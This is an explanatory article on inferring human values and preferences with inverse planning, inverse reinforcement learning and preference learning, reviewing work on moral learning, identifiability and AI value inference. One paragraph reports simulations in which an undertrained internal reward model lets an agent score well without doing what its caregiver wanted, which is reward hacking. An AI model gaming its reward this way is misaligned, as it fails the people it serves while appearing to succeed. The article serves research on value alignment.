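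For that, the model needs internal alignment, in which learners revise their principles to fit their attachments. They try to minimize

Σ (how much they value a person − how much their principles tell them to)²

Suppose that Ana puts a weight of 0.6 on kin and 0.2 on all people, so she values her sister at 0.8. She befriends a stranger, and her affection adds 0.6 to the 0.2 he gets under her principles, so she now values him as much as her sister. If the only other person she knows is a stranger she values at 0.2, her best compromise is to raise the weight on all people to 0.5 and lower the weight on kin to 0.3. Her sister still counts for 0.8, but every stranger now counts for 0.5.

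Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the racial views Huck grew up with. Huck's values can change without his copying Jim's. But a person in this position could also treat the friend as an exception, or let the friendship cool. Hatred can have the opposite effect. In the simulations, an impartial learner that came to hate a member of its own group narrowed its concern to kin and direct reciprocity.

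### Simulating change over generations

To explore how these motives would affect a whole society, the researchers started with agents who cared mainly about kin and their in-group. In each generation, new learners watched the previous one, inferred its values and set their own by external and internal alignment. Some also formed an attachment to someone other than their caregiver.

When 25 percent formed such attachments at random, impartial values prevailed within three generations. When the same proportion formed them in line with existing contact, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake narrower ones, because agents seldom met anyone from the other group. With random attachments, a rate of 15 percent eventually produced a complete shift, but 5 percent changed values very little. When the researchers switched off internal alignment, values barely changed at any of these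 rates.

They also started a society with impartial values and let its members form attachments mostly within their own groups. The society stayed impartial because people who value everyone already value their friends. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". However, these agents formed only positive attachments, and the effect of hatred on a single learner suggests that hatred could make such a society less impartial.

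These results come from simulations, not data on people. The researchers chose how strong the attachments were and how many agents formed them. They also assumed that agents would notice and resolve any conflict between their attachments and their principles, though they point out that people often love someone without changing their view of that person's group. The figures of three and ten generations are therefore weak evidence of how fast any real society would change. The more useful result is the testable prediction that attachments across group lines will change people's general principles more than attachments within a group will.

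### Machines that learn values

The 2017 paper discusses AI only near its end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a machine could start with a broad set of moral principles and learn how to weight them, partly from the values of the people it watches or works with. They say this fits well with cooperative IRL, in which a robot has to learn the reward it shares with a person.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how much structure to build into a machine. With too little, it would learn slowly and generalize badly. If it had learned a separate weight for each person in Ana's life, for instance, it would have no basis for predicting how she would treat a brother it had never seen her with. But a machine with too much structure would miss the variety of real moral views. If it allowed only for kin-favoring and impartial theories, it would misread someone who cared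 most about friends. They raise the possibility that a machine could learn faster by asking people about ambiguous cases.

They do not say whose values such a machine should adopt, though the choice matters a great deal in their model. A machine strongly attached to one user would end up with that user's values, good or bad. One with weaker attachments to many people would end up closer to their average values, which might still neglect anyone most of them neglect.

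In *Value Internalization* (2024), Frieda Rong and Kleiman-Weiner later studied how a learner might keep its values after its teacher leaves. In their simulations, a caregiver rewards an agent for good behavior, and the agent uses this feedback to train an internal model of the reward, which takes over when the caregiver leaves. Agents with such a model kept the behavior they had learned, which they would otherwise have lost, and extended it to unfamiliar situations. But if the model had too little training, an agent could find ways to score well on it without doing what the caregiver had wanted.

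This resembles the way some developers fit a reward function to human judgments and then use it to train a language model. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent only has to predict what the caregiver will reward, whereas the 2017 learner works out which principles would explain the caregiver's choices.

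## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

Inverse planning, IRL and preference learning can all use the softmax rule, and their formulas can look almost identical. But researchers apply them to different data and judge them by different standards.

| | Inverse planning | IRL | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers observe | A few actions in a situation they have modeled | Actions, often many, in an environment they have modeled | Choices between alternatives |
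| What they infer | Goals, beliefs, intentions or moral weights | A reward function | A score for each option, or a change in a model's behavior |
| What they assume | A planner, a list of possible motives and a prior | A planner and a general form for the reward function | A rule linking scores to choices |
| What counts as success | Matching the judgments of human observers | Recovering the reward, or acting well on it | Producing behavior that people approve of |

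Inverse planning and Bayesian IRL are the same computation when the possible reward functions are just the possible goals and both use the same planner, prior and β. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built a Bayesian IRL system this way in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), following the setup of early theory of mind models. The two methods still have different aims. Suppose a driver takes a scenic detour because she is lost, and onlookers conclude that she likes the view. Inverse planning, as a model of the onlookers, should reproduce their conclusion, but an IRL estimate of her reward function should not.

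Economists also use the softmax rule, but they explain it differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a tradition that assumes people choose perfectly but an observer cannot see everything that affects their choices. A commuter who takes the slow road one day in eight might be making a mistake or collecting a parcel. A low β can therefore reflect what the observer doesn't know, even if the person chooses perfectly.

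### The case for preference learning

In the inverse planning studies described so far, researchers had to model each situation by hand, laying out the mazes, drawing the trolley diagrams and choosing the 18 features of the Moral Machine dilemmas. Nobody could list every state and action in a request such as "help me write to my landlord". Preference learning needs only two draft letters and someone who can tell which is better. That person doesn't have to explain the choice or be able to write either letter. A neural network can learn which features of the letters predict people's choices, and developers can extend it to other requests by collecting more comparisons.

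IRL can also work on a large scale when a model of the situation already exists. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The project could rely on a road network that specifies where a driver can be and which turns are possible, but there is no equivalent map for a conversation.

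The weakness of preference learning is that anything that influences a choice affects its scores. If people favor long answers because they look thorough, the reward function will reward length. Correcting for this requires a model of how people judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using human judgments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) discusses methods that vary β between annotators or types of feedback, and objects that lowering β for a whole scenario also discounts feedback from people who avoided the bias.

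### What choices leave undetermined

Even unlimited data on someone's choices might not be enough to determine how reliable they are, which is a problem of identifiability. We can infer only the product of their reliability, β, and the utility gap between the options, not each one separately.

| β | Utility of x minus utility of y | Probability of choosing x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
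| −1 | −2 | 0.88 |

In both of the first two rows, the person prefers x. The difference between the rows hardly matters for a machine that serves only her, but it can matter for one that weighs her preferences against someone else's. Suppose a robot cooks for two housemates. Mia picks curry over pasta 88 percent of the time, and Tom picks pasta over curry 73 percent of the time. If β is 1 for both, curry is worth 2 more than pasta to Mia and pasta is worth 1 more than curry to Tom, so curry gives the higher total. If Tom is careless and his β is instead 0.25, pasta is worth 4 more to him, and the robot should cook pasta.

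In the third row, the person prefers y but usually picks the option she values less. If this explanation is wrong, a machine that relies on it will still predict her choices perfectly but give her the opposite of what she wants.

We may not be able to rule out a negative β just because it seems needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They model a person as a reward function paired with a planner that turns it into behavior. Any reward function can account for any behavior if paired with a suitable planner. They also assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

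Take an invented example. Every night Sam sets an alarm for six, and every morning he turns it off and sleeps until eight.

| Explanation | What Sam values | How Sam chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Getting up at six | Plans sensibly at night, but gives in to sleepiness in the morning |
| Empty | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever his values |
| Perfect success | Doing exactly what he does | Always takes the action he values most |
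| Perfect failure | Avoiding exactly what he does | Always takes the action he values least |
| Reversed | Not getting up at six | Acts as the ordinary Sam would if his values were the opposite |

All five explanations predict the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. The empty, perfect success and perfect failure explanations need little more than a record of what Sam does. The ordinary explanation is longer because it also has to specify when sleepiness prevails and by how much. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs. A machine that favored short explanations would therefore tend to reject the ordinary explanation, which is the one most people would give.

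The result depends partly on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language. They show formally that reversing the values adds little complexity, but they only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the ordinary explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones.

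### Assumptions about human minds

People still judge each other's aims and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, could settle the rest. One might be that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, which rules out a negative β. Language models may have learned many such assumptions, because people often write about what others wanted and where they went wrong.

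Kleiman-Weiner's models contain normative assumptions too. A reversed Hank, who wants the five people on the main track dead but always chooses the plan he values least, would also throw the switch. The 2015 model excludes him by assuming that agents follow their best plan. It also gives malice a low prior probability. The 2017 model also assumes that a few principles, such as kinship and reciprocity, explain most of what people owe one another. With assumptions like these, an observer can learn a lot about someone's values from a few choices.

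The assumptions are harder to verify. The 2015 model only matches the judgments of observers, who could be wrong about Hank and who differ from one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study that found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behavior, so a model fitted to one group could be wrong about the other.

The Moral Machine study's model predicted people's own choices, but every prediction would be the same if the signs of β and all 18 weights were reversed. The study's success therefore supports its features and its group prior, but not the assumption that people value the lives they choose to save. Even with that very safe assumption, it would still be hard to infer what Sam values, because observers could reasonably disagree about whether he lacks willpower or simply likes his sleep.

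Kleiman-Weiner's priors supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, but much of it comes from observers. Their usefulness depends on how well people already understand one another, and is lowest where observers share a mistake.

### When mistakes look like values

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random and independent of each other. If Sam sleeps in on nine mornings out of ten, a model with β = 1 assigns sleeping in a utility 2.2 higher than getting up. Observing more mornings at the same rate would strengthen this estimate, even if Sam regretted sleeping in every time.

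People also make mistakes because they fail to notice things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice. They gave an IRL method 100 of these drives, along with the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or parked cars. The method assumed that the drivers saw everything, and although it could add a reward for driving on ice to explain their routes, it still fitted the routes poorly. The original drivers crossed two icy patches about equally often, but drivers simulated from the fitted values mostly crossed only the first, and some never reached the goal.

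A model that allowed for overlooked objects did better, as expected, because the researchers had used the same model to create the data. It could also recover how strongly simulated drivers tended to ignore ice or cones. It was less accurate for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers paid attention to them despite a bias against doing so. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers, and they assumed that the observer already knew the drivers' values.

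Other people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. Suppose the observer assumes only that her choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking her favorite. The paper proves that the observer can then learn to pick well for her, but has no guarantee of learning how much she likes the other genres. The observer can learn this too if she instead follows the softmax rule with a known β and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate. Her inconsistency then helps, because the observer can estimate roughly how much less she likes comedies than thrillers from how often she still chooses a comedy.

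Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study a different limitation, which is that nobody can plan everything in advance. In one of their games, an agent has to collect a gem from a maze of locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its key on the nearest door and get stuck, because it didn't look far enough ahead to see that it needs two other keys.

Their model agent looks ahead until it has used up a limited, randomly chosen amount of search. It then follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the agent's actions. One planning error can then explain a long detour that the softmax rule would have to treat as a series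 of separate slips.

In a pilot study, eight people inferred the agent's goal from ten paths, six of which involved backtracking or failure. The limited-planning model correlated with their judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. A larger test measured how often each method found the true goal. Halfway along the paths, the limited-planning model ranked the right gem first 74 percent of the time, against 60 percent for a version of Bayesian IRL that had seen the paths in advance, but three quarters of the way along, the Bayesian IRL version led by 80 percent to 74. Without seeing the paths in advance, Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing, because its calculations were too large to finish.

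Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines should not treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. Their model avoids this mistake when someone fails for lack of foresight. Sam knows what will happen when he turns off his alarm, so inferring what he wants would require a different model.

### Predicting people as programs

Kleiman-Weiner's own lab has also tried predicting behavior without inferring goals. An onlooker can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross, without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, designed a system called ROTE to make predictions of this kind. A language model reads a record of what an agent has done and writes many short Python programs that could have produced it. ROTE then applies Bayes' rule:

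P(program | actions) ∝ P(actions | program) × P(program)

Each program's prior is the probability the language model gave to its text. Each program predicts one action at a time, with a small allowance for error, and ROTE combines the predictions of the most probable programs.

The researchers first tested ROTE in a grid world with ten scripts, which ranged from walking back and forth between two walls to carrying a green block to a corner. In a second test, ten people acted out their own interpretations of these scripts. A third test used a household simulator in which agents run by language models did chores. The table shows each method's best result across three small language models. The inverse planning method, AutoToM, uses a language model to suggest possible goals and beliefs.

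| What the system had to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several moves by scripted agents | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Several moves by people | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| The next action of a household agent | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the moves of the human players. ROTE predicted the next move about as accurately as these participants did. It did better on some repetitive routines, while people did better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE could also reuse its programs when the same scripted agent appeared in a new layout, and it still outperformed the other methods.

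Two features of the comparison favor ROTE. The researchers had asked the human players to follow scripts, and AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests that it couldn't work properly with such small models. The results are therefore weak evidence against inferring goals. In the household simulator, ROTE did worse when it had to write programs in a strict format of fixed states and transitions, and the researchers suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

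Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their method predicts only actions. Suppose a woman walks clockwise around a building every evening. A short program could predict every turn, whether she was guarding the building or exercising. If the owner installed an alarm system, a guard might gladly go home, but someone exercising would want to keep walking. A machine with only the program could not determine which goal to help her pursue.

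Some programs do contain goals, such as taking a block to a corner, but not the reasons those goals matter to anyone. Even a perfect version of ROTE would only predict everything a person does, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes a machine can do. Short programs tended to predict well in these tests, but when several accounts predict equally well, the machine cannot use brevity to determine which one describes the person's values.

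### From known choices to new ones

A machine that learns from past choices also has to infer which features of those choices will matter in later ones. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn people's underlying values or their surface preferences. In one example, a user repeatedly chooses an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a justice-promoting one that writes formally.

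Nine models followed the underlying value only 30 percent of the time on average, and each did so less often than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 percent, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 percent. The newest model dates from April 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

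The examples fit both explanations equally well, so by Bayes' rule they should not change the prior odds between value and style. Adding more examples, up to 40, indeed made almost no difference. The low scores therefore reflect a bias toward surface features rather than a misreading of the evidence. But most choices still followed style even when the explicit instruction removed the ambiguity. The models did well when the researchers told them which value the user held, so they seem to have had trouble inferring it. A prior like those in Kleiman-Weiner's models could favor moral explanations, but it would then lead to the wrong inference about a user who simply liked formal writing.

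People face a similar problem when they try to infer a language model's objectives. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian IRL to estimate a range of objectives that would explain a model's behavior, narrow that range as evidence comes in, and flag prompts for which the estimate is unreliable.

Many of people's values never show up in their choices at all. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people have never had occasion to act on this preference, but anyone can infer it from their wish to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines should likewise infer values from other values, using what a person believes about causes and effects:

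value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. Being vaccinated is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10), or 6, to her, even if she gets nothing else from it. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine could work this out without having seen her make a medical decision.

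De Font-Reaulx objects that IRL might instead conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, because a utility function records how much she values each outcome but not why. The objection applies most clearly to preference learning, which can score an option without representing what it leads to. Planning models already include some of this information. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, for instance, a step has value for the dot only because it leads toward the goal. But the researchers had to supply the map of the maze, and for most human values a machine would have to learn the equivalent map from what people believe.

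A person may value something because of a false belief. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it does little harm, and leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke.
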